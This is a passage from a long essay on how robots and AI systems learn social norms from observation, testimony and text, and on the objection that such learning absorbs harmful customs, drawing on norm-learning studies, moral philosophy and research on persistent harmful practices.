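After the sign, for example, belief is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16, and plausibility is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Each new piece of evidence narrows the interval between them by a fifth, whether or not the sources agree. The interval's width therefore shows how much evidence the robot has seen, and its position shows whether that evidence is mostly for or against the norm.

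Fixed weights also make the latest evidence count most. If a robot's belief that shouting is permitted starts at 0, it would reach 0.67 after the robot watches five people shout in a row. The method lets a designer reduce this effect by lowering p2 as evidence builds up, or by giving a librarian more weight than a child.

The robot in this example treats a person's behavior as an endorsement of that behavior. Sarathy and colleagues write that when somebody is quiet in the library, the learner may take that person to endorse the norm of being quiet. By the same reasoning, it would take a visitor who talks to endorse talking, and every driver who littered in Cialdini's garage to endorse littering.

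### Confident and wrong at the boardroom door

Sarathy and colleagues tested their method on survey data, not on a robot. They gave the answers from the second study to two simulated agents, as if each were watching people act while moving through a library and into a boardroom. Agent 1 could always identify which room it was in, but Agent 2 could not reliably do so near the doorway, so it counted its observations there towards the norms of both rooms.

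| Permitted? | Share of people who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

Agent 1's intervals all contain the true figure, while Agent 2's all miss it, some only slightly. Agent 2's intervals are also narrower, because counting the same observations twice gave it more data. It ended up more certain than Agent 1 that talking is fine in a library, and it was wrong. Nobody had taught it anything false, but it had learned the boardroom's norm correctly and attributed it to the library.

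### Pepper asks permission

*What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a trial of the same representation on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The experimenters steered Pepper by hand through ten rooms at Penn State University: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each one, Pepper turned its head to film the room, then either named its type or said that the type was new. An experimenter then typed in the correct label. Pepper was right about four of the five rooms whose type was new to it and four of the five whose type it had already seen.

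Pepper then asked about norms. It could perform six actions, such as talking loudly, listening and walking, and it chose up to three at random to ask whether each was permitted there. The limit of three was arbitrary, but the experimenters thought more questions would annoy a person. The experimenter typed yes or no, based on the results of earlier norm studies.

Pepper learned that it could talk loudly in kitchens but not in the other four kinds of room. It also learned that it must not capture images with its camera in a bathroom, though by then it had already filmed the bathroom to identify the room.

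Most of the learned intervals were [0, 0] or [1, 1], because a single answer made Pepper completely certain. When the experimenter forbade quiet talk in one library and then allowed it in the other, the interval became [0, 0.5], so Pepper still leaned towards no. Other results include [0.5, 1], presumably from a yes followed by a no. If so, Pepper leaned towards whichever of two conflicting answers it heard first.

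In the trial, a real robot, Pepper, recognised rooms and collected norms for them in about a minute each. The researchers left following those norms for later work, so the trial doesn't show that Pepper can do it. Pepper relied entirely on one person's typed answers to learn which actions were right, and it would have accepted the opposite answers just as readily.

### Weighing what people say

A robot in a care home would hear from many people, and some would contradict each other or not mean what they said. Dempster-Shafer theory can handle this kind of testimony. The robot gives each statement a weight equal to the chance that the speaker is sincere, and leaves the remaining weight uncommitted, counting it neither for nor against the statement.

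Suppose a night nurse, chatting in the corridor, tells the robot that it doesn't have to knock before it enters a resident's room. The robot rates her sincerity at 0.8. Later a trainee tells it that it must knock, but his manager is standing beside him, so the robot rates his sincerity at only 0.5. It then combines the two statements by multiplying the weights:

- Both are sincere: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The statements contradict each other, so the robot discards this part.
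- Only the nurse is sincere: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which supports "no duty to knock".
- Only the trainee is sincere: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which supports "a duty to knock".
- Neither is sincere: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which supports nothing.

The remaining parts add up to 0.6. Dividing each by 0.6 gives a belief of 0.67 that there is no duty to knock and a belief of 0.17 that there is one, and leaves 0.17 undecided.

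This rule has some advantages over the running update in the library. The order of the statements doesn't matter, and with some extra bookkeeping the robot can avoid counting the same statement twice. If the robot always keeps a little doubt about every speaker, no one person's statements can completely override everyone else's.

Finding the sincerity figures is the hard part. A robot could estimate how often it would say what it really thought in the speaker's position, and assume that other people are like itself. But a new robot has no experience to base this estimate on.

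Sincerity is also the wrong thing to measure when deciding how a robot should behave. The method gave the nurse more weight because she was at ease and the trainee less because he was under pressure, so a robot that simply acted on the result would walk in unannounced, even though residents probably want visitors to knock. The method shows what a group believes, whether or not the belief is decent, which makes it useful for predicting what people will do or noticing that they need correcting.

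### Working back from conduct to rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches behaviour and infers what rewards would explain it, which reverses the method that Balkenius and colleagues use for their robot.

Suppose a robot sees carers knock and wait for an answer, though walking straight in would be quicker. The algorithm looks for rewards that would make waiting the best choice. If carers wait ten seconds but go in if nobody answers within a minute, then the penalty for entering unannounced must be worth more than ten seconds of their time but less than a minute. The robot can then apply this penalty in rooms where it has never watched anybody.

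The method assumes that people mostly do what is worth doing, so it infers what matters from what they put up with. On an understaffed ward where nobody waits at the door, the robot would learn a penalty of nearly zero for entering without waiting and conclude that privacy is worth almost nothing. It could not tell that the carers were ashamed of rushing.

Malle and colleagues also object that the algorithm can't distinguish actions that serve the person from actions that serve the community without more information. They say it has trouble with norms that apply only to certain roles, so after watching a classroom it would infer that the teacher was breaking the rules. And because it learns values for actions rather than norms, they argue, a robot using it couldn't state a norm to someone who asked why it had knocked.

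Kasenberg tries to recover the norms themselves. His algorithm searches for short statements, such as "always knock before entering", in a logic that can express "always", "at some point" and "until". To measure how badly a record of behaviour breaks a statement, it counts the fewest moments that would have to be deleted for the record to comply. It ranks statements higher when people break them much less than a machine moving at random would. In an invented example, the carers' record might need 2 deletions to comply with the knocking rule, and a random machine's record 40. Neither record would need any deletions for "never walk through walls", so that rule explains nothing about the carers' behaviour and the algorithm passes over it.

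This helps the algorithm avoid mistaking behaviour that is merely physically convenient for a norm. It could still mistake buying ice cream for one, because people at the beach buy far more of it than a random machine would, even though nobody requires them to. Kasenberg reports that the algorithm found norms that explained the behaviour in several simple settings.

People often have to compromise between norms, so he has a companion method that estimates how much weight they give each one. If carers break off a conversation whenever an alarm rings, the method infers that they give more weight to answering the alarm. This is useful for a robot in a dilemma, but it is also another way for the robot to learn a bad custom. It could learn a good list of norms from the staff and still learn from their compromises that the comfort of difficult residents comes last.

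### Company as a reward

The roboticists Rolf, Crook and Steil propose another approach, in which human company serves as the robot's reward. A robot that hurt or annoyed people would be left alone, and it would learn to avoid whatever had driven them away. They offer a roadmap for research and do not report an experiment.

Letting robots learn norms from the people around them is appealing because nobody has to write down what counts as annoying. But Malle and colleagues don't want any robot to learn how it should behave by trial and error among real people. Training it in a virtual world first would avoid this, though they suspect that building such a world may be as hard as programming the norms in directly.

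Rolf, Crook and Steil also point out that adding up rewards lets good conduct offset harm. Most reinforcement learning systems do this, combining everything the designer cares about into one weighted sum. Say a care robot earns 1 point for each pleasant visit and loses 5 for bruising somebody's arm. If it hurries, it makes nine pleasant visits and bruises one resident, for a total of 4. If it takes care, it has time for only three pleasant visits and hurts nobody, for a total of 3. The robot learns to hurry. Raising the penalty to 50 doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that could fit in enough extra visits by hurrying would still score higher.

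Kasenberg's system handles part of this problem. It counts only violations, so a robot that obeys a norm gets a penalty of zero and can't build up credit to offset later violations. But it still adds the penalties together, so one serious violation can get a smaller total penalty than a long series of minor ones.

Under this proposal, the robot takes people staying with it as evidence that it has acted well. This works best with people who are free to leave. A bedridden patient has to stay however the robot treats her. Other people may stay for bad reasons, such as enjoying the robot's insults about their neighbours, and the robot would then learn to make such insults.

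### Norms absorbed from text

Robots driven by foundation models instead get most of their norms from the model's training. Before the model controls a robot, its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of writing. To predict how a story continues after a man reads his sister's diary, the model has to learn that people tend to mind having their diaries read. The developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as answers that people have rated highly.

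Text fills some of the gaps that observation leaves, because people often write about prohibitions and give reasons for them. A language model learns to treat something as right because writers did, or because raters liked answers that did. It can therefore learn a prejudice that many writers share, just as it learns good manners.

Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee that a robot will act on it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 550 simulated everyday scenes. They gave a model a first-person view of each scene and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across the road, and asked it for a plan. The model could always reach the goal either by following the norm, for instance by using the crossing, or by breaking it. The instructions didn't mention the norm.

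Plans from three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the researchers stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8%. In scenes that called for staying out of a private room, it rose from 0.7% to 71.3%.

Without help, Gemini 3 Pro had followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. The researchers then gave it five general norms from a bank of 150,000, which raised this only to 24.5%. Describing the relevant objects and people in words, without mentioning any rule, raised it to 67.1%. Evidently the model had already learned the norms but failed to recognize that the scene called for one. The comparison is a little unfair to the norm bank, since nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant. Zhao and colleagues also decided for themselves what counted as a breach, and they warn that their norms are not culturally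 universal.

Some customs exist in only one building, so a model can't have learned them from its training data. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a new employee at a care home who has to work out where to walk, when to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. To test whether models could learn such norms on the spot, the researchers made up 50 arbitrary ones, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. A model entered a simulated café, shop or similar place as a newcomer and had 200 steps to discover the norm. Whenever anyone broke it, a red cross briefly marked the offender.

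The researchers then tested whether the newcomer could finish a task without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7% of tests. People reached 88%, but that figure uses only the best attempt at each norm, so it is probably too high.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and hardly at all from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It then saw others make 173 moves that broke this rule without penalty, but did not drop the rule until it was penalised itself. Human participants, by contrast, reported learning mainly by watching others, or from a combination of watching and their own mistakes. Li and colleagues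 also fine-tuned a small model for the task, which raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7% but barely improved its learning from others' behaviour.

This is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes that a robot will learn norms as a child does, from the people around it. A red cross in a café simulation harms nobody, but a care-home robot that learns mainly from its own violations has to upset a resident for each lesson. The simulation also made learning easier than it would be in a real care home, because every violation drew an immediate and public penalty. Where staff overlook the mistreatment of certain residents, a robot that learned from penalties would have no evidence that anything was wrong.

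### Democratic robot learning

In 2015, Malle proposed a way to decide whom a robot should learn from. His starting point was the film *Chappie*, in which a robot that knows nothing grows up partly among criminals and picks up their habits. He thinks a robot that can learn anything from anyone is as likely to become a bully as a saint.

Malle prefers what he calls democratic robot learning, in which programmers build in a few fundamental norms, including preventing harm, politeness and respect, and the robot learns the rest from the community it lives in. He contrasts this with reactionary robot learning, in which programmers forbid the robot to learn anything socially undesirable. The built-in norms resemble what other researchers call moral axioms, principles that no later evidence can overturn.

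If one person teaches a robot to share and another teaches it to steal, the robot asks the community to find out which of them most people regard as the legitimate teacher. Malle reasons that at least a majority of a community's members typically hold its norms. If the robot misbehaves anyway, engineers can go through the record of its decisions and correct the fault, which nobody can do with a human brain.

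Four years later, Malle and colleagues still favoured this kind of combination as the safest design for the foreseeable future, with a larger starting set of legal, moral and social norms. They expected some people to try to corrupt such robots, but answered that children also face bad teachers and that we have to trust communities to make up for them.

Asking the majority is a sensible way to stop a single thief from teaching a robot bad norms. It works less well when people misjudge what others accept, as the landlords did about renting to unmarried couples. A robot would get a better answer by asking them what they themselves accepted than by asking what the others accepted. Asking the majority fails when the majority itself holds bad norms. Malle recognises this danger and thinks the greatest threat from robots may come from hatred between human groups, because a robot that learned this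 hatred could turn on anyone it counted as outside its community. He says society will have to keep robots from learning it, but he doesn't say how.

The built-in norms are supposed to help here, but in Malle's design they are abstract. More specific norms define what politeness means in a particular place and when one fundamental norm may override another, and the robot learns most of them from the community. The night staff in the care home could therefore teach the robot that a difficult resident who complains of pain is looking for attention, and that ignoring her does no harm, without changing the programmers' rule against harm.

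## The objection that a robot is only as good as the norms it absorbs

If the care home had employed kinder night staff, the same robot and software would have brought the resident her painkiller. It would have acted well only because of who happened to teach it. The computer scientist Taylor Olson makes this objection to every machine that learns its norms purely from people in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022).

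### Right by luck

Olson's argument runs as follows:

1. A machine that learns norms only from data believes whatever the data supports.
2. With bad data, it would have believed the opposite just as readily.
3. So when such a machine is right about a moral question, it is right because it happened to get good data.

Philosophers call this epistemic luck, which means holding a true belief only because one happened to receive good evidence. Olson directs the objection at the method of Sarathy and colleagues, among others, and at a system he built with his adviser, Kenneth Forbus.

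He separates normative belief, which rests only on facts such as what people say and do, from normative knowledge, which rests on correct moral first principles. A convention such as wearing a suit to a meeting can't be a matter of epistemic luck, because people have to learn it from others and no deeper principle could show that those others were wrong. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, illustrate the contrast with Nazi Germany. It would be unreasonable to say that the Nazis should have saluted with the other arm, but their persecution of Jews was wrong by a standard that did not depend on German opinion.

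To find out what kind of belief a machine has, Olson would adapt the questions that Turiel put to children. Researchers would train the machine on ordinary norms and then on the same norms reversed, teaching it, for instance, that one should hit people with a bat. A machine with moral knowledge would adopt the reversed conventions but still condemn the hitting, while one that had learned only from data would accept the hitting too.

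But a belief can depend on evidence without being right by luck. A nurse who reads a thermometer would believe something else if the reading were different, but she isn't lucky to be right, because the reading depends on the temperature. A robot that learned from people's approval would be in the same position if approval depended only on what is right. But approval also depends on habit, self-interest and fear of the neighbours, so Olson's objection is strongest where a community has a motive to approve of something cruel.

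Olson also thinks a machine needs some moral principles that learning can't overturn, but he acknowledges a difficulty, which is that somebody has to write them in. The machine would then hold them "because God says we should", with its programmers in the role of God, and the principles would reflect somebody's opinion as much as a neighbour's remarks do. Olson takes this difficulty seriously and answers that the principles should be so abstract that they depend little on any one society's outlook. Even then, whether the robot gets good norms seems to depend on luck, though in who programs it rather than who teaches it. But programmers can publish a handful of principles for others to criticise, which nobody can do with thousands of remarks overheard in a corridor.

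### From what people do to what they should do

Hume made the related point in the eighteenth century that statements about how things are do not by themselves entail anything about how they ought to be. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) apply this point to machines that learn values from people. They illustrate the mistake with the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. They point out that "values" can mean what people find desirable, which a machine can learn by watching them, or ethical principles, which it cannot learn from observation alone.

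An engineer could bridge the gap between facts about people's values and a moral conclusion by adding a premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, accept that this would bridge it, but they ask what justifies the premise. Justifying it with more facts about people would reopen the gap. The premise is also hard to believe as a moral principle, because whole societies have practised and condoned slavery.

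Engineers could instead choose whom the machine learns from. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues point out that it learned to behave well because these pedestrians did. On a crowded New York street, it might have become a "demon wheelchair". Whoever picks out the polite pedestrians is already applying an ethical principle. Kim and colleagues consider this a reasonable approach, as long as the trainers state and defend the principle.

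Good teachers are also hard to find. Kim and colleagues cite research on people who act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by discriminating when they hire. Professional ethicists, whose judgments the Andersons used to train their systems, are as easily swayed by irrelevant factors as anyone else.

Leaving something out of the data is also an ethical choice. The Moral Machine, a website from MIT's Media Lab, has collected over 30 million answers from people in more than 180 countries about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. If a culture valued the lives of an ethnic minority less, a car built on that culture's answers would put the minority at greater risk. The designers could reply that their scenarios never mentioned race, but Kim and colleagues argue that they have then excluded a real part of the culture's values for ethical reasons while accepting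 the rest without any ethical check.

The gap between "is" and "ought" does not show that a robot cannot learn norms from observation. Observations do not logically entail the laws of physics either, yet physicists learn from them. But a false law of physics eventually predicts something that fails to happen, which exposes the mistake. A robot that has learned a cruel norm from people who endorse it will keep seeing them endorse it, and if endorsement is its only evidence, it will never find evidence against the norm.

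In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) notes that the same recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and argues that no amount of further data can settle which. That is an overstatement, since later choices may reveal that the first was a whim, and private choices may reveal conformity. But even when more data shows that people are deeply committed to a norm, it doesn't establish that the norm is right.

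### A harmful custom, counted

We can quantify this with the updating rule that the robot used in the library. Suppose a robot waiter starts work in a town whose cafés refuse to serve one ethnic group, and nine in ten people there think the cafés should refuse. The robot keeps an interval for the norm "one should refuse to serve these people", starting from [0, 1]. It counts each clear yes as 1 and each clear no as 0, and gives new evidence a weight of 0.1.

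The average answer is 0.9, so the estimate x stops drifting when x = 0.9x + 0.1 × 0.9, which gives x = 0.9. Each answer also narrows the interval by a tenth.

| People heard | Average belief | Average plausibility | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

In any single run the values would vary around these averages, typically by about 0.07 once the interval is narrow. By the fiftieth person the robot has almost no uncertainty left about the custom, but it is no closer to detecting that the custom is wrong.

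Suppose the estimate stands at 0.90, and a woman the café turned away explains what it is like to be refused food in front of her children. The robot counts her as a 0, and the estimate falls to 0.81. Nine more customers who like the custom raise it to 0.93. Her reasons have no effect beyond that single 0. The figures would have been the same if the custom had been to take off one's shoes at the door.

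The rule has worked as its designers intended. Sarathy and colleagues use the centre of the interval to estimate how widely a community endorses a norm, and 0.9 is the correct estimate. In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, Olson and Forbus describe this task, inferring a population's view from what its members say, as descriptive ethics. The robot goes wrong when it assumes that it should do whatever people think it should do, and so turns a customer away. A designer could give the woman's word more weight than that of the other nine customers combined, but would first have to decide, independently of what the customers say, that the custom was unjust.

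### Huck Finn's conscience

People can be in the robot waiter's position too. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) takes its main example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He has grown up believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, he can't give Jim up. He tells them the man is white, and despises himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

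Bennett points out that Huck has principles and arguments for following his conscience and betraying Jim, and nothing to set against them except that he feels sick. Bennett calls this feeling sympathy, and distinguishes it from a judgment about what one ought to do. Huck decides that he is no good at doing right and gives up trying, without ever concluding that slavery is wrong.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, followed his conscience over his sympathy. He praised his S.S. generals for having "remained decent fellows" after seeing hundreds of corpses side by side. He described mass murder as a heavy burden he had to bear, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to inner conflict. Bennett thinks the theologian Jonathan Edwards had an even worse morality. Edwards held that sinners deserve eternal torture and that the saints in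 heaven will rejoice to see it, and he apparently had no sympathy to overcome.

A robot that only learns norms has something like Huck's conscience with nothing to oppose it. Malle expects robots to follow moral norms more consistently than people do, because robots have no selfish needs that conflict with those norms. That consistency is an advantage when the norms are good. But a robot that consistently followed the norms Huck was taught would have handed Jim over, and Jim stayed free because Huck failed to follow them.

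Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their feelings. A mother who can't bear her sick child's screams may be wrong to keep the doctor away. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little for anyone. But he thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies and sometimes revise the principles. He cites the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him against the idea that it is sweet to die for one's country.

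In *Moral Worth*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly (2002) credits Huck with more than sympathy. On her reading, Huck has come to see through his time with Jim that Jim is a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. He protects Jim because he sees this, so he acts for the right reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". She contrasts him with Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is generally acceptable but that killing a fellow Jew is not. Ron would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish, so he does the right thing by accident. A robot waiter in a tolerant town would be more like Ron than like Huck, since it would serve everyone only because the customers approved.

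Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that Bennett and Arpaly overlook the end of the novel. A family of planters is holding Jim in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Instead they spend three weeks acting out an escape from an adventure story. They hide a piece of candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats and snakes. Huck shows no concern. Even on the river, when Jim talks of rescuing his children from slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, whom he has never met, not for the children.

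Clarke concludes that a slave society had shaped Huck's sympathies as well as his principles, and that people need conscious moral reasoning to overcome bad assumptions. If he is right, giving a robot empathy may not be enough to correct its norms, because a robot that learned whose distress matters from the people who taught it its norms would ignore the same victims they do.

### What "bad norm" can mean

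Anyone who calls the café's custom bad is judging it by some standard, and philosophers disagree about what that standard is. Bennett says that by a bad morality he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He can't prove that his own morality is better, and relies on his readers to agree with him about slavery and genocide.

A moral realist thinks there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes. For a realist, the town is mistaken in the same way as a town that believes the earth is flat, and the robot has accurately learned its mistake. But realism gives engineers little practical help, because neither they nor the robot can look up the moral facts.

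A relativist thinks that acts are right or wrong only by the standards of some community. The robot waiter behaves well by the town's standards. Outsiders can condemn it by their own standards and refuse to sell the town any more robots, but they can't say that the townspeople have missed a truth that holds for everyone. The simplest form of relativism also implies that a local campaigner against the custom is wrong until the majority agrees with her, which is hard to accept. A more careful relativist could look for conflicts within the town's standards. If the townspeople also believe that nobody should turn away a hungry person, the robot has learned two conflicting norms.

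Constructivists think that people make moral truths by reasoning, and that a norm is sound only if it would survive a fair procedure, such as having to justify it to everyone it affects. The café's custom fails this test because the people it excludes have good reason to reject it. The majority can therefore be wrong even if no moral facts exist apart from human reasoning. The robot recorded the woman's explanation only as a 0, though a constructivist would consider it the most important evidence the robot received.

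In her 2017 Aeon essay *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini asks whether morality stands above human practice or is a human creation. She calls the first view "Celestial" and finds it in Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. On what she calls the "Organic" view, which runs from Aristotle through Hume to Bernard Williams, morality grows out of the nature and culture of the beings who live by it. The Celestial view is close to moral realism, although many constructivists also claim Kant. Rini says the Organic view is not simple relativism, because people have to reflect on what they inherit. For example, much of their culture values men more than women without plausible justification, and people who want to live consistently will try to resolve this.

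On the Celestial view, robots should share human morality only if humans already get it roughly right. Otherwise, robots should be morally better than humans. Rini imagines a driverless car that is taking two children to school when three others appear in the road. It swerves into a flooded ditch and drowns its passengers, because two deaths are fewer than three. People could not tell whether such a machine had surpassed their morality or gone badly wrong, and she expects they would shut it down. A decent robot in a cruel community would probably be shut down too, since most of the waiter's customers would think it was broken if it started serving everyone.

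One problem with the Organic view is that robots differ from humans, so a morality suited to humans may not suit them. A robot trained to think like a human might one day ask why, and the true answer would be that this was useful to people. Rini proposes treating such machines like adolescent children. People would argue with them and accept moral choices they dislike, as long as the machines can give reasons that people can at least understand. People would step in only to prevent obvious, immediate harm. She says good parents raise a child who can reflect on their beliefs rather than copy them perfectly. A robot that only counts endorsements can't reflect on beliefs, so her proposal would not help the waiter.

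### Replies to the objection

Defenders of norm learning can reply that humans learn morality the same way. Malle observes that people are born ignorant and grow up in communities where everybody teaches them. If a robot with good teachers is merely lucky, then so is a well-brought-up person. The cases of Huck and Himmler suggest that this is largely true.

But children don't simply absorb what they hear. Turiel's four-year-olds said that pushing was wrong even if the head teacher allowed it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2015) argues that culture shapes a child more than the parents' wishes do, and evolution more still, whereas people author a robot as they would a novel and can determine even its goals. Olson adds that putting a person through millions of corrupting examples would take years or even lifetimes, while a machine could go through them easily.

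The comparison with humans therefore shows at most that a robot that learns its norms in a cruel town may be no worse than the people there. The cafés would still turn people away, and a manufacturer could copy the robot's norms into robots in every café in the country. Bryson's point also offers engineers some hope, because if people author robots, they can try to build in some of what evolution has given children.

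Another reply is that most norms of most communities are harmless. This is probably true, and it greatly limits the objection. When a robot learns how to queue or what to wear, the community's opinion is all there is to learn, so the robot doesn't need luck to learn the right norm. But harmless norms don't offset a harmful one. If the waiter has learned 199 harmless customs, such as putting the fork on the left, and one custom of refusing to serve certain people, most customers would find it excellent, but it would still turn the same few people away every day.

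Malle also expects a robot's community to correct it if it starts to go wrong. This should work for mistakes that the community recognises. If a robot heard people chatting at the checkout desk and concluded that talking was fine everywhere in the library, a librarian could soon correct it. In the café, correction would teach the robot the bad norm, since people would complain if it served everyone. The excluded customers could complain too, but only the owner can change the robot, and the owner agrees with the majority.

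Communities do reform in time, and a robot that kept learning would follow them. If support for the custom fell from nine in ten to one in ten, the updating rule would bring the waiter's estimate below one half after seven people, on average. Few prejudiced humans change their minds that fast. Spizzirri sees the danger in freezing a system's values so that they no longer respond to the world around it. If the manufacturer had switched off learning at the factory, the waiter would go on refusing people long after most of the town had stopped supporting the custom.

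A robot that follows opinion this quickly would revert just as quickly if the old prejudice returned. It also can't start a reform, because somebody else has to change people's minds first. It may even delay one. The landlords who were willing to rent to unmarried couples underestimated how many others were willing too. The townspeople could make the same mistake about the cafés, because they would still see a robot enforcing the custom at every door even after most of them had privately turned against it.

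## Accidental corruption: do machines pick up harmful customs?

The café custom is invented, but people have kept up real customs that were just as harmful, sometimes long after many had stopped believing in them. A machine that learned its norms from such people could learn to do harm even if all its teachers meant well.

### Why harmful customs last

One reason harmful customs persist is punishment. Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) uses a mathematical model of social evolution to show that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose each villager loses 3 points a year by following a custom. If a villager breaks it, the others shun her, and she loses 10 points while each villager who shuns her loses 1. She would save 3 points by dropping the custom but lose 10,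 so she keeps following it.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that villagers who follow the custom but leave the shunning to others do slightly better than those who shun, so shunning should die out. Boyd and Richerson's answer is a population of moralists, who also shun anyone who fails to shun. A villager who refuses to join in then saves 1 point but loses 10. The calculation is the same whether the custom is to share food or to turn away a minority, so a bad custom can last once nearly everybody enforces it. The calculation doesn't show how the custom became common, or how often real people punish those who fail to punish.

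A custom can also last because any family that drops it alone will be worse off. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) explains Chinese footbinding this way. Families bent the smaller toes of girls aged about six to eight under the foot and kept it bandaged day and night, to produce a foot about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died, and the survivors could hardly leave the house. Mackie recounts that some parents thought the practice useless but went along with it so that their daughters could marry well. He compares them to Swedish drivers, who had to switch to the right-hand side of the road all together because anyone who switched alone would have crashed.

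The Manchu rulers of China tried to ban footbinding in 1665 and failed completely. From 1874, reformers had more success by forming societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, their children could marry one another, so keeping the promise did not hurt their chances of marrying. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. A robot that learned its norms there in 1889 would have had nearly unanimous evidence for a custom that was gone thirty years later.

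The robot might not have learned much by asking whether the custom did any harm. Mackie also discusses infibulation, in which women cut a girl's genitals and sew them almost shut. Sudanese women told an interviewer that their urination was normal. When she asked how long it took, they said "Normal-about 15 minutes". They had all undergone the operation before puberty, so they had nothing to compare it with.

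### What a robot would learn in Riyadh

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured how far visible behaviour can differ from private opinion. They anonymously asked 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes. They then offered the men money for correctly guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82% said yes and 92% underestimated how many others did. But only 4% of young married men in a national survey had a wife who was working outside the home.

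A robot that watched these men's households would see almost no wives going out to work and might conclude that they shouldn't. It would overhear little on the subject, since many of the men said they rarely discussed it with male friends and relatives. It would have to ask each man privately for his own opinion, as with the landlords who misjudged one another.

The researchers found little sign that the men had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. When they used a method that hid each man's individual answer, they still estimated support at 80%. A more serious limit is that supporting women's right to work commits a man to very little. When the researchers offered the men in Riyadh a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app, only 23% chose the app.

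The figure was 32% among men who had first learned how many others in their session supported women working. Three to five months later, 16% of these men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. A robot that asked people privately and then told them the totals could therefore help a community drop a custom that few people believed in.

### Judgments from a crowd

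Delphi, a system the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from people's stated judgments rather than their behaviour. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced it, describes a collection of 1.7 million of these judgments, the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi's makers built the collection by combining existing datasets in which crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks, had judged everyday situations, without changing the judgments.

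Delphi learned to take context into account. It answered that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of new examples from the collection. GPT-4, without special training for the task, matched them on 79.5%.

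These figures measure agreement with a group of people, most of them educated white Americans. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) point out in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* that researchers in this field often test a model on judgments from the same population that supplied its training data. If that population shares a prejudice, a model scores higher for having learned it.

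Taking a vote does not solve this, because it filters out many unusual opinions but makes common ones look even more common. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the preprint, describes how three crowdworkers checked each free-text judgment by majority vote. If three in ten crowdworkers share a prejudice and the three are chosen at random, the prejudiced view gets a majority about 22% of the time. If nine in ten share it, that rises to about 97%.

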